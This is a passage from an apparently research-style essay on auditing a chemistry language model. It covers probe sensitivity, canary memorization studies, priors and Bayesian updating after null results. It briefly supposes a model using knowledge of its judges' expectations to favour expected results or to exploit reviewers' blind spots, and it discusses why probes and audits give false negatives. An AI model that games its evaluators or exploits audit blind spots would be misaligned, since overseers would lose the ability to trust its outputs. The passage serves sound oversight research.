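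They could make a more serious mistake if all their doses lay above the step. Gu and colleagues fitted a power law to the training time models needed to reach 40% accuracy when biographies made up at least 30% of the data. When biographies made up 25%, models needed more than 2.9 times as long as the power law predicted. Similarly, if the chemistry probe detected 80% of copies at 300 documents and 95% at 1,000, a smooth curve through those points would predict 50% at 100 documents, even though the true rate might be zero.

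If the rate were zero because the copies had learned nothing, the auditors could not use them to measure how well the probe detects small amounts of knowledge. They would need another way to produce copies that know a little, such as training on less informative documents.

The curve can also be smooth when each copy learns abruptly at a threshold dose. If random differences in training give the copies different thresholds, the share of copies above their threshold rises gradually with the dose. In the example curve, 5% of copies would have thresholds below 10 documents and another 5% would have thresholds above 1,000. More held-out notes would not improve detection in copies below their thresholds.

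### Shortcuts and other shapes

Skills can also have a frequency threshold below which models don't learn them. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of text that included comparisons of countries' areas. When these comparisons made up 0.01% of the data, or about 110,000 tokens, the models never learned to compare areas. At 0.1% they began to learn after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000.

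The models that saw too few comparisons learned instead to name the country in a particular position in the question, regardless of its area. A chemistry copy with a small dose might likewise learn that "surprisingly" often comes before a high yield without representing what the experimenter expected. The auditors' behavioural check has to rule out such shortcuts before they count the copy as a successful plant.

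Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found a smooth curve instead. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted paraphrased documents about them into training data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances. This may be compatible with the results of Gu and colleagues, since 2,048 facts take up much less storage than hundreds of thousands of biographies. Multiple-choice questions also give credit for partial knowledge, which could make the curve look smoother, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because Gu and colleagues also saw abrupt changes in the loss, a continuous measure.

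Gaber and colleagues also found that training on a fact in one language barely helps a model answer questions about it in another. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, it helped only 0.9% as much as training on the fact in the language of the question. Transfer was about zero between two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. If the original chemistry model picked up hints about experimenters from reaction codes, the number of English documents in the copies' training data would be a poor measure of the equivalent dose.

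More repetition can reduce what a model retains. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) further trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the same documents for 100 passes. The model's recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its loss on the text kept falling. A dose-response curve measured in passes may therefore rise and then fall, so a logistic curve, which can only rise, may not fit it.

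Prior knowledge also affects the curve. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models fine-tuned on the identifiers of medical terms learned those they already had partial knowledge of at about 2.6 times the rate of the others. A general language model has partial knowledge of many facts about people before auditors plant any. A model trained only on chemistry data presumably has much less, so auditors who used a general model's curve would probably overestimate how much their own copies learn from a given dose.

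### Dilution and timing in Hubble

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on how repetition affects learning at a larger scale. The researchers trained pairs of models that differ only in whether extra texts were inserted into the training data. These texts included book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

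Because the number of copies is random, the texts with zero copies are a fair comparison for the rest. Wei and colleagues tested how well several methods could tell inserted texts from uninserted ones, using the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The AUCs for one of these methods, MinK%++, in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens were:

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
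|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Test questions | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

Detection is close to chance for a single copy and nearly perfect for 64. With more copies it gets slightly worse, but this is due to the method rather than the model, since a simpler method based only on the loss reaches an AUC of 1.0 for all three kinds of text at 256 copies.

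Repeating a text the same number of times had a weaker effect in the larger training set. The insertions together made up 0.08% of the 100 billion tokens and 0.016% of the 500 billion, and on nearly every task the models trained on more data retained the inserted texts less well. If auditors plant a thousand documents in a short run of further training on a copy of a model, those documents make up a much larger share of that run's data than a thousand stray remarks did of the original training data. The copy may therefore learn more from the documents than the original model did from the remarks.

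Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models, inserting texts during only part of training. The final model did not remember texts inserted only during the first quarter. It remembered more when all the insertions came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Planting material through further training puts it at the very end, where these results suggest it would have the strongest effect. The chemistry company's stray remarks were presumably scattered throughout training.

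### OpenAI's canaries

A canary is a synthetic training record that contains a known secret. Researchers insert canaries into training data and later test whether the model reveals the secrets. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how much the test result depends on how researchers insert the canaries.

They measured what a model remembers by its exposure. If the secret is a four-digit code, the model assigns a probability to each of the 10,000 possible codes, and the researchers rank the codes from most to least probable. Then

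exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

Exposure reaches its maximum of log₂(10,000), or 13.29, when the model ranks the true code first. A model that has learned nothing about the code would still rank it in the top 5,000 about half the time, so the median exposure by chance is about 1. Exposure can therefore detect weak memorization even when the model would never write out the code.

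In one set of experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to classify queries from bank customers. They made 64 canaries by adding an invented customer name and a four-digit reference to queries, and trained the model to include both in its answer. In most runs they masked the reference in the query, so the model could produce it only by remembering which reference went with which customer. They replaced ordinary queries with canaries to keep the number of training examples at 10,003.

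When all 64 canaries appeared four times each, median exposure was 3.36, which corresponds to a rank of about 970. In other runs, a quarter of the canaries appeared four times and the rest appeared 16, 32 or 64 times. The canaries that appeared four times in those runs had a median exposure of 13.29.

A detector that reports any code the model ranked in the top 100 would have flagged at least about 90% of the canaries that appeared four times in the mixed runs, but fewer than half in the runs where every canary appeared four times. An auditor who plants several doses in one copy to avoid training more copies could therefore greatly overstate sensitivity at low doses. If the original model saw only a few stray remarks about experimenters, it had no heavily repeated ones to help it learn them. Each chemistry copy should therefore receive only one dose.

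The mixed runs also contained more canary examples in total, 1,856 compared with 256, so this comparison does not show whether the higher doses or the larger total made the difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the total fixed in an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of 64 canaries, with each canary appearing eight times. Moving the second set from just after the first to just before it raised exposure for 86% of the canaries in the first set, with a median increase of 4.77.

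One possible reason is that the earlier set taught the model the format of a canary. In a single run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each replaced that set. Median exposure was 1.16, compared with 7.21 for the repeated set and 1.91 with no second set. Seeing the format many times was not enough by itself to raise exposure in this run, but the explanation remains uncertain because the test was run only once.

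Hubble suggests the opposite. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one kind of insertion (copyright, privacy or test-set), and each behaved much like the model that received all three. But Hubble's insertions made up less than a thousandth of the data and belonged to different domains, while the canaries in the mixed OpenAI runs shared one format and made up almost a fifth of the training examples. Planted documents about experimenters would resemble one another much as the canaries did, so the OpenAI result is the more relevant warning for the auditors.

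Placement mattered about as much as companions. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each canary eight times, within the first, middle or last fifth of training. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was either constant or decayed gradually towards zero. The median exposures were:

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
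| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Decaying | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the most recent canaries are followed by less training that could overwrite them. With a decaying rate, the last steps barely change the model, so it learns little from canaries that arrive late. The comparison between the two rows is imperfect because the decaying rate started twice as high as the constant one. In experiments with four models that process images and text, the researchers matched the peak rates and saw the same reversal every time. Auditors who continue a model's training at the tiny learning rate used at the end of the original run could plant many documents and teach the copy almost nothing.

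Whether the model could see the code in the query had the largest effect. When the code was masked, exposure reached the ceiling at 16 appearances. When it was visible, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the query, and when the researchers put in a different code, it repeated the new one every time. In an experiment on financial questions, Qwen3-14B saw each visible code 512 times, and its median exposure was only 0.87.

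Training rewards a model for remembering something only when it can't get the answer more easily from the text in front of it. If a planted story includes the sentence "the chemist was sure the reaction would fail", a copy of the model can predict the chemist's later surprise from that sentence. A real laboratory note usually leaves the expectation out, so the model has to infer it. A model may therefore learn less about inferring expectations from a thousand such stories than from a few dozen notes that leave the expectation out.

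### Canaries in DNA models

DNA is one of the few restricted domains in which canaries have been tested. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 canaries, each a random sequence of 64 bases, into sets of 1,000 longer sequences, with 25 canaries at each of 1, 5, 10 and 20 copies. They fine-tuned four genomic language models, which are trained on DNA sequences instead of text, then gave each model the beginning of a canary and searched for the rest among its high-probability continuations.

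Repetition affected the four models very differently. A small transformer built for the study yielded 8–12% of canaries at one copy and 88–100% at 20 copies. HyenaDNA's rate rose more slowly, reaching 18–40% at 20 copies. Evo, which has 7 billion parameters, yielded every canary after a single copy when the surrounding data came from real genomes. DNABERT-2's rate stayed at about 12–15% regardless of the number of copies.

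Extraction gave little evidence that DNABERT-2 remembered the canaries, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sequence, gave much stronger evidence. When the surrounding data were random DNA, so that canaries and ordinary sequences had the same composition, the model's average perplexity was 1.74 for canaries and 2.69 for unseen sequences. Extraction recovered many canaries from the small transformer, but its perplexity was almost the same for canaries and unseen sequences. An auditor who calibrated only one of these measures could get a flat curve from a model that had learned the planted material.

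The design has three weaknesses for estimating sensitivity. All four doses were in the same training run, so the rates at one copy may be too high for the reason the OpenAI experiments revealed. The canaries also made up 900 of the 1,900 sequences in each training set. No canaries had a dose of zero, so it is unclear how much of DNABERT-2's flat 12–15% is memory rather than lucky guessing.

### Strings, relations and people

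Canary studies test whether a model can reproduce a particular string, and Merullo and colleagues tested whether one linear map describes a whole set of facts. The chemistry auditors want to know whether their model represents what a person believes, and the results of either test are weak evidence about that.

A model can recall a relation well without representing it very linearly, or the reverse. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of edits with the linear map worked. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. At one point during training, 65% of edits worked for foods and their countries of origin, but only 42% of answers were correct.

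Hubble comes closest to testing for knowledge of people. Some of its chat logs belong to users with invented personalities, which the chats reflect but don't state. The models remembered the chats, but when given a username, they did little better than chance at picking the user's personality from ten options. When given a personality and asked to pick from ten usernames, they did best on chats with 64 copies, with 34% accuracy compared with 10% by chance. Hubble also includes biographies, and at high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about a person from the name alone more accurately after training on paraphrases than after training on exact repeats.

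The capacity argument suggests that a model may need less exposure to learn a concept of persons than to memorize a string, so it could understand experimenters even if it cannot recall any remark about one. A birth date helps a model predict one sentence, whereas knowing that chemists describe expected failures differently from unexpected ones could help it predict thousands of notes by different people. If a model uses its capacity where that reduces prediction error most, it could learn the general pattern from remarks that are each far too rare for it to remember.

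## What prior should a null result be combined with?

Before seeing the result, the auditors need to judge how likely the model is to have the knowledge at all and how much of it the model would have. Someone who knows how companies clean laboratory notes may be almost certain that some remarks about experimenters remained, but only a few. If a probe detects only large amounts of knowledge, a null result should barely change that person's mind.

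### Chess models and their players

A language model trained on a narrow subject can learn to model people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves. Lichess publishes each player's Elo rating, which measures playing strength from past results, and Karvonen used these ratings to train linear probes on the models' activations between turns 25 and 35.

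The best probes separated players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the 16-layer model and 88.6% in the 8-layer model. In networks of the same design with random weights, the best probes reached 69.3% and 70.2%, because even a random network passes on some information about the moves, and strong players move differently from weak ones. Training therefore added about 20 percentage points. The task was also fairly easy, because most Lichess players in the dataset are rated between 1550 and 1900 and the probe only had to separate the extremes. When a probe had to estimate the exact rating, its average error was 150 rating points in a trained model and 215 in a random one.

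Karvonen also showed that the models use this information. Karvonen computed a "skill vector", the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games, and added it to the activations while the models played the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the 16-layer model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe had classified 99.4% of such games as weak players' games, so without the vector the model may have been predicting weak players' moves. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%.

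Skill is a simpler property than belief, and representing it was unusually useful for the chess models' predictions because nearly everything they learned to predict was a person's decision. Much chemistry data, by contrast, records what molecules did. Representing the experimenter won't help a model predict a melting point, but it might help predict which reaction a laboratory tried next or how someone described a failure. The prior should therefore depend on the kind of data and on who produced it. Blevins and Quigley identified authors from molecules only among people with more than 30 publications and 600 molecules, and even then, classifiers for some individual authors did little better than chance.

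*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a newer chess study, does not count as a second example. It examined Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human players at different levels. Maia-2 receives both players' rating bands as inputs, so finding skill in its activations would show only that it had retained this information.

The study is still relevant to the prior, because it shows how little a model's behaviour can reveal about its knowledge. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the input rating is low and finds the best move when the rating is high. Probes for 172 features of the position, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average at every rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. So if the chemistry model seems clumsy when asked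 about people, the auditors shouldn't lower their prior much. The comparison is imperfect, since Maia-2's training rewarded it for imitating weak players and the chemistry model has no similar reason to underperform.

### Where self-description comes from

A model can acquire material for a self-model at different stages of training. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning follows, in which they train it on a much smaller set of example conversations between a user and an assistant. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one self-describing phrase through both stages of OLMo 2's training, using the open model with 1 billion parameters.

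Šekrst prompted the model with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the probability that the next word was "feelings". The probability was 0.0013 after pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and 0.246 after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a dataset close to the one used for pretraining, and about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning data.

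Pretraining had already given the model some knowledge of AI systems. It mentioned them in the third person in 29% of its continuations, but it seldom wrote as one, and in 74% of the cases when it did, the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Fine-tuning raised the share of continuations in which the model referred to itself as an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%.

This habit of speech is weak evidence of a self model. When Šekrst asked the finished model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts. Removing the markers of the chat format cut its first-person references to being an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. Still, the result is a reason not to set the prior from the share of relevant text alone, because the fine-tuning data were less than 0.02% of the size of the pretraining data. If the chemistry company fine-tuned its model on conversations with an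 AI assistant, the auditors should raise their prior for a self model much more than they would for a few mentions of AI in the chemistry data.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the effect of removing text about AI from pretraining data. Its blocklist flagged 9.3% of the documents, though the filtered data still contained basic facts about AI. The model trained on the filtered data chose the misaligned action in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Removing the documents therefore affected behaviour, but the scores don't show whether a self-model remained, because a model could choose between the two actions in each scenario by predicting what a decent person would do.

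### What filtering leaves behind

Some of the best evidence on how well developers exclude unwanted text comes from models trained only on historical writing. Their developers try to remove everything written after a cutoff date, and it is fairly easy to check for leaks by testing the models on later events. The tests below examine the models' answers or how well they predict text, rather than probing their activations.

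Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The cleaning rules deleted passages containing certain later names and dates. A search for those same names and dates then found almost nothing, which only confirmed that the rules had run. A search for markers that the rules didn't use found prefaces from the 1840s, 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, and at least four whole books that appear to have been written after the cutoff. The four books make up 0.05% of the text, and Liu has no total for the other late material.

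None of Liu's tests of the model would detect this residue. The main test compares how poorly the model predicts accounts of events after 1840 with how poorly it predicts accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. A higher ratio means that the later events are less familiar. In a smaller version of the model, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16 when Liu added later court records and books equal to 2.7% of the training text, so this test detected the added material. In a second test, models had to match people born after 1840 with their courtesy names (formal names adopted by educated adults). This test missed the added material, with a score of 0.34 both with and without it, which Liu attributes to the added books seldom mentioning such names. The four late books contain only about a fiftieth as much text as Liu added.

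Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked several history models about events before and after their cutoffs. Under a strict score, an answer had to give the correct year and some information that wasn't in the question. Their own model, TypewriterLM, met this standard for 0.1% of later events (one in 1,168), but for only 6.2% of earlier events. An older model, TimeCapsuleLLM, gave no correct answers about events before or after its cutoff, so its null result on later events is not evidence that it lacks later knowledge. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series that the catalogue had dated by the year the series began.

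The same test also missed a known leak. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that their model, which has a cutoff at the end of 1930, has knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, although they filtered its data for anachronisms. In Luo and colleagues' test, the version of talkie trained for conversation recalled 34.5% of earlier events under the strict score and none of the 1,025 later ones. Under a looser score that ignored the year, 0.9% of the later events counted as leaks.

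Filters aimed at one kind of dangerous or specialised knowledge seem to leave less of it behind. EleutherAI's strictest filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents for containing terms linked to biological threats. The resulting model scored at chance when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. It still lacked the knowledge after further training on unrelated text, whereas the same training quickly restored knowledge that researchers had suppressed in another model after pretraining. This is good evidence that filtering removed most of the knowledge the test measures. The unfiltered model is the positive control, but it learned from the full amount of such text, so its score doesn't show how well the test detects a small amount of remaining knowledge.

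Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, estimated how much of a model's ability to predict medical text remained after they filtered medicine out of its training data. They calculated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, this was about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computation if they had removed whole documents and less than a seven-thousandth if they had removed individual tokens. Some of the remaining ability presumably came from knowing ordinary English. A prior over how much knowledge remains should thus depend heavily on the kind of filter a company used.

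### Which cases are similar enough?

The auditors' prior depends largely on which of several possible reference classes they choose. A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency they use as the starting probability for a new one.

One reference class is narrowly trained models that researchers have probed for some trait of the people behind the data. It includes the chess models and the network that tracked the mood of Amazon reviewers, and both searches succeeded. If every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, two successes out of two would give an expected rate of 3/4. If two other teams had found nothing and never published, the expected rate would be 1/2. With so few cases, the estimate depends mostly on guesses about unpublished failures. Researchers also tend to look for traits where they expect to find them.

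History models are a second reference class. Most of those that someone examined closely still contained unwanted text. Liu mentions another model, meant to be trained only on Chinese text from before 1424, whose maker later found an eighteenth-century editorial layer in 19% of the documents. This class supports a very high prior that some remarks about experimenters reached the chemistry model. But a leak into a history model counts even if the model has learned only a date or a name, while the auditors are looking for a representation of what a person expected.

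EleutherAI's filtered models form a third class, which a company might prefer because those models scored at chance. Their filter looked for terms such as "pathogen". A chemist's doubts aren't marked by such distinctive terms, so they would be harder to filter out.

The closest reference class would be chemistry models probed for a representation of the experimenter's expectations, but there appear to be none. The auditors can instead divide the question into parts. Suppose they are 95% sure that some revealing remarks reached the model, and think there is a 50% chance that those remarks, if they did, taught it to represent expectations. Multiplying these gives about 48%. They should then add a little for the possibility that the model inferred expectations from experimenters' choices, as the chess models inferred skill. A prior of about 50% is therefore reasonable for the example, though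 someone could defend 20% or 80%.

### Averaging over unknown amounts

The auditors also need a prior for the amount. Suppose they think that a model with the representation is equally likely to have 10, 100 or 1,000 documents' worth. On the example curve, the probe detects these amounts 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Let wᵢ be the prior weight on each amount and mᵢ the miss rate at that amount. The probability of a null result, if the representation is present, is the weighted average

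m = Σ wᵢmᵢ = (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.50

The curve assumes no false alarms, so a null result halves the odds of presence and lowers a 50% prior to 33%. With the same three detection rates and a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability would be 34%. An auditor who used only the detection limit of 1,000 documents would calculate 4.8%.

| Knowledge in the model | Probability before the probe | Chance of a null result | Probability after a null result |
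|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 10 documents' worth | 16.7% | 95% | 21.1% |
| 100 documents' worth | 16.7% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 documents' worth | 16.7% | 5% | 1.1% |

The null result almost rules out the largest amount, 1,000 documents' worth, but makes the smallest, 10 documents' worth, more likely than before. A null raises the probability of any possibility under which it was more likely than it was overall, and the chance of a null was 95% with 10 documents' worth, compared with 75% overall. If the representation is present despite the null, the probability is now 63% that the amount is 10 documents' worth, 33% that it is 100 and 3% that it is 1,000. The null result therefore mostly shifts belief towards the representation being absent or small, and does little to distinguish between those two.

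The weights matter about as much as the probe. If the auditors gave the three amounts, from smallest to largest, weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the average miss rate would be 77% and the null result would lower a 50% prior only to 44%. With the weights reversed, it would lower the prior to 19%.

The result also depends on the smallest amount that counts as presence. Suppose the auditors add a fourth possible amount, one document's worth, and weight all four equally. The example probe would almost never detect it, so the probability of presence after a null rises from 33% to 38%. Adding even smaller amounts would push it closer to 50%. The auditors therefore have to fix a minimum amount before they run the probe, because otherwise they could add small amounts afterward until the null result looked as weak as they wanted.

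The auditors can base the weights partly on a search of the training data. As in Liu's audit, the search should use markers that the cleaning rules didn't use. If it found that revealing remarks made up 0.05% of a 300-million-token run, that would equal 500 of the example's 300-token documents. But the amount of text is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it, so the auditors should spread the weights widely around that count.

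### What to report when people disagree about the prior

Suppose the company thinks there was a 10% chance that its model would represent experimenters' expectations, while a critic thinks there was a 90% chance. Both accept the same test results, including the probe's detection of all 30 planted copies. If they use the average miss rate estimated from those copies, then after a null result the probability that the representation is present is 0.4% for the company and 23% for the critic.

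| | 30 copies, upper bound on miss rate | 30 copies, average miss rate | Three equally likely amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a null, from a 10% prior | 1.1% | 0.4% | 5% |
| After a null, from a 50% prior | 9.1% | 3.2% | 33% |
| After a null, from a 90% prior | 47% | 23% | 82% |
| Highest prior that leaves at most 5% | 34% | 62% | 9.5% |

The first two columns assume a 5% false-alarm rate and apply only to the amount planted in the 30 copies. The third column uses the example curve.

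The auditors could avoid the argument by reporting only the likelihood ratio of the null result, so that the company and the critic can each apply it to their own prior. This works well for a single amount. For presence in general, the ratio is an average over amounts, and the two sides may also disagree about the weights. The auditors should therefore report a ratio for each amount, which in the example is 0.95 for 10 documents, 0.50 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000. Some readers will take 0.05 to mean a 5% probability of presence, which is true only if the prior was about 50%.

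Using a range of priors gives readers actual probabilities. With the average miss rate from the 30 copies, priors from 10% to 90% give probabilities from 0.4% to 23% that the knowledge is present. If the company would release the model at either end of that range, the dispute over the prior makes no practical difference. If the decision would change somewhere within the range, the null result hasn't settled it. Whoever chooses the ends of the range can pick them to get the conclusion they want, so the two sides should agree on them before the probe runs.

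The auditors could also work backwards from a target. To leave a probability of presence of at most 5%, the posterior odds must be at most 1/19, so

highest acceptable prior odds = (1/19) / likelihood ratio

With the average miss rate from the 30 copies, the highest acceptable prior is 62%. Anyone who thought the model was less likely than that to have the knowledge can accept the conclusion, and the critic has to defend a higher prior. For 10 documents' worth of knowledge on the example curve, the highest acceptable prior is 5.2%, so only someone who already thought the model very unlikely to have that much can reach the target.

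This last method is probably the most useful for a public claim, because it shows readers exactly what they have to believe. The claim should still include the ratio for each amount. A company that reported only the 62% would be using the amount its probe detects best, and readers worried about smaller amounts couldn't tell that the probe had almost no chance of detecting them.

### Do small amounts matter?

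The importance of the remaining doubt depends on how harm grows with the amount of knowledge. In the example with three amounts, the model's expected knowledge is 185 documents' worth before the probe, counting absence as zero, and about 24 after a null result. If harm were proportional to the amount, the null result would cut the expected harm by 87%, even though the probability of presence fell only from 50% to 33%. If ten documents' worth were enough to cause the full harm, the expected harm would fall by only a third.

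Some evidence suggests that scattered fragments of text can teach a model a usable skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short French passages inside them. But whatever text about biological threats slipped through EleutherAI's filter did not teach its models enough to score above chance when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each answer. A plausible reason is that every French passage gives practice in the same language, whereas facts about different viruses have little in common. Chemists' ways of expressing doubt are probably more like French, so the auditors should worry more about small amounts of text containing them than about a few leaked facts.

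The harm also depends on how the model could be misled or misused, or could mislead others. If a historian is testing whether a model could have predicted an election, a single leaked result invalidates the test. A chemistry model might need only a rough sense of its judges' expectations to favour reactions they expect to succeed. It would probably need to know much more to anticipate which flaw a particular reviewer would overlook.

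A model can also get the missing knowledge after the audit. EleutherAI's filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A chemistry model with a slight grasp of experimenters' expectations might make good use of candid notes pasted into its prompt, although a model never trained on such language might not understand them.

Further training can also add knowledge, and filtering isn't the strongest available protection against that. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with pretraining steps that actively made a model worse at medical text. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model protected by filtering alone before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The chemistry company's filtered model might therefore learn about experimenters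 fairly quickly if a customer trained it on the experimenters' correspondence. The auditors would then need a new prior and a new probe result for the customer's version.

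## What must be true for planted knowledge to stand in for incidental knowledge?

The auditors have measured how often their probe detects planted knowledge. But how strongly a null result suggests that the original model lacks knowledge depends on how often the probe would detect incidental knowledge. The auditors can use the first rate to estimate the second only if the probe detects planted knowledge about as easily as incidental knowledge.

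### Equal detection at equal amounts

Let d be the amount of knowledge in a model. The representativeness assumption is that, for every d,

P(null | incidental knowledge of amount d) = P(null | planted knowledge of amount d)

The inference needs less than this. The posterior odds of presence are proportional to the miss rate, so an overestimated miss rate only makes the auditors too cautious. It is enough if incidental knowledge is no harder to detect:

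P(null | incidental knowledge of amount d) ≤ P(null | planted knowledge of amount d)

Suppose the probe misses the knowledge in 5% of the model copies where it was planted and raises false alarms on 5% of clean copies. If the auditors start with a 50% probability that the company's model has the knowledge, these rates imply that a null result lowers it to 5%. If the probe misses only 2% of models with incidental knowledge, the correct figure is 2%, so the auditors' estimate is cautious. If it misses 40% of them, the correct figure is 30%, about six times what the auditors told the company.

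This one-sided form makes the auditors' task easier because they don't have to reproduce accidental learning faithfully, which may be impossible. They can make plants that are deliberately faint or indirect. If these are at least as hard to detect as incidental knowledge, the calculated probability is an upper bound. The auditors still need some reason to believe that their plants are that hard to detect.

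The assumption is a substantive claim only if the auditors measure d without using the probe. If "1,000 documents' worth" means whatever knowledge the probe detects as easily as 1,000 planted documents, the equation is true by definition, but a null result no longer limits what the model can do with its knowledge. The auditors could instead compare models with equal scores on their behavioural check, which tests whether a model predicts an experimenter's surprise. If they count documents, they also assume that a stray remark teaches the original no more than a planted document teaches a copy. Otherwise the original could know more than a copy trained on the same number of documents.

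### Spiked samples and real residues

When chemists test food for pesticides, they add a known amount of pesticide, called a spike, and measure the share they get back, called the recovery. But the residue, the pesticide already in the food, may have bonded to it chemically, so extraction leaves some behind. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, warn that if the spike is less firmly bound than the residue, its recovery will be too high and the final result too low. Harsher chemicals could free the residue, but they might also destroy it.

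Barwick and Ellison (1999), in *Measurement uncertainty*, give this difference its own factor. They write the recovery for a particular sample as

R = R̄m × Rs × Rrep

where R̄m is the average recovery of the method, Rs adjusts for the particular type of sample and the concentration, and Rrep describes how well spiked samples represent real ones. The corresponding equation for an audit is

sensitivity to incidental knowledge = sensitivity to planted knowledge × Rrep

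The representativeness assumption is that Rrep equals 1, and its one-sided form is that Rrep is at least 1. If Rrep is 0.8 and the probe detects 95% of planted copies, it detects 76% of models with incidental knowledge.

Chemists can estimate Rrep by buying reference materials that contain a certified amount of the substance. Eurachem/CITAC's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026), a guide from two analytical chemistry organisations, advises using materials that match the real samples in the chemical form of the substance, the surrounding material and how the two bind. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent for auditors, which would be a model with a known amount of incidental knowledge about people.

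Chemists can also correct a reading by dividing it by the recovery, so that 8 milligrams at 80% recovery becomes 10. Eurachem/CITAC allows this only if the laboratory knows that the recovery applies to the sample in question. A reading of zero stays zero after the correction. In an audit, a poor Rrep instead makes a null result weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Chemists prefer to add a spike to a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance, but they can manage without one. In one of the Eurachem/CITAC examples, a laboratory measures 35.21 micrograms of phosphate per litre in river water, and 66.30 after adding 30.00. The increase of 31.09 gives a recovery of about 104%. The chemistry auditors have no certain blank either, because every copy they make starts from the model they are unsure about. But they can't simply subtract the original model's score, because probe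 scores don't add up as concentrations do. If the original model already contains a little knowledge about experimenters, the planted copies contain that knowledge as well as the new material, and their detection rate will overstate how often the probes would detect the original's knowledge alone.

The most fundamental problem with the comparison to pesticide testing is that planted and incidental knowledge might be different representations altogether. A pesticide molecule is the same substance whether a chemist or a farmer added it, and only its binding differs.

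Thompson and colleagues conclude that no valid correction exists for the bound part of a residue. A laboratory that suspects bound residue is present should state that its method measures only the "available" amount. Auditors could likewise limit their claim to knowledge available to their probe. That would be honest, but the company wants a claim that covers everything the model knows.

### Written statements and scattered hints

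The chemistry auditors' planted documents describe chemists who expect a reaction to fail and are surprised when it works. The company tried to remove such passages from the original model's training data. The remaining evidence of what chemists expected is mostly in their choices, such as how much expensive material a laboratory risked on a reaction or how often it repeated one that had failed. A model might learn how confident a laboratory was from these choices, much as the chess models learned players' skill from their moves.

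The resulting representation could differ in content from the planted one. If it tracks only how much money a laboratory spends, the model doesn't represent belief, and the probe's null result is correct. If it tracks confidence but responds to quantities and repetitions instead of words such as "surprisingly", the null result is a false negative. The auditors can test for this by planting notes in which the experimenter's choices are the only evidence of what they expected.

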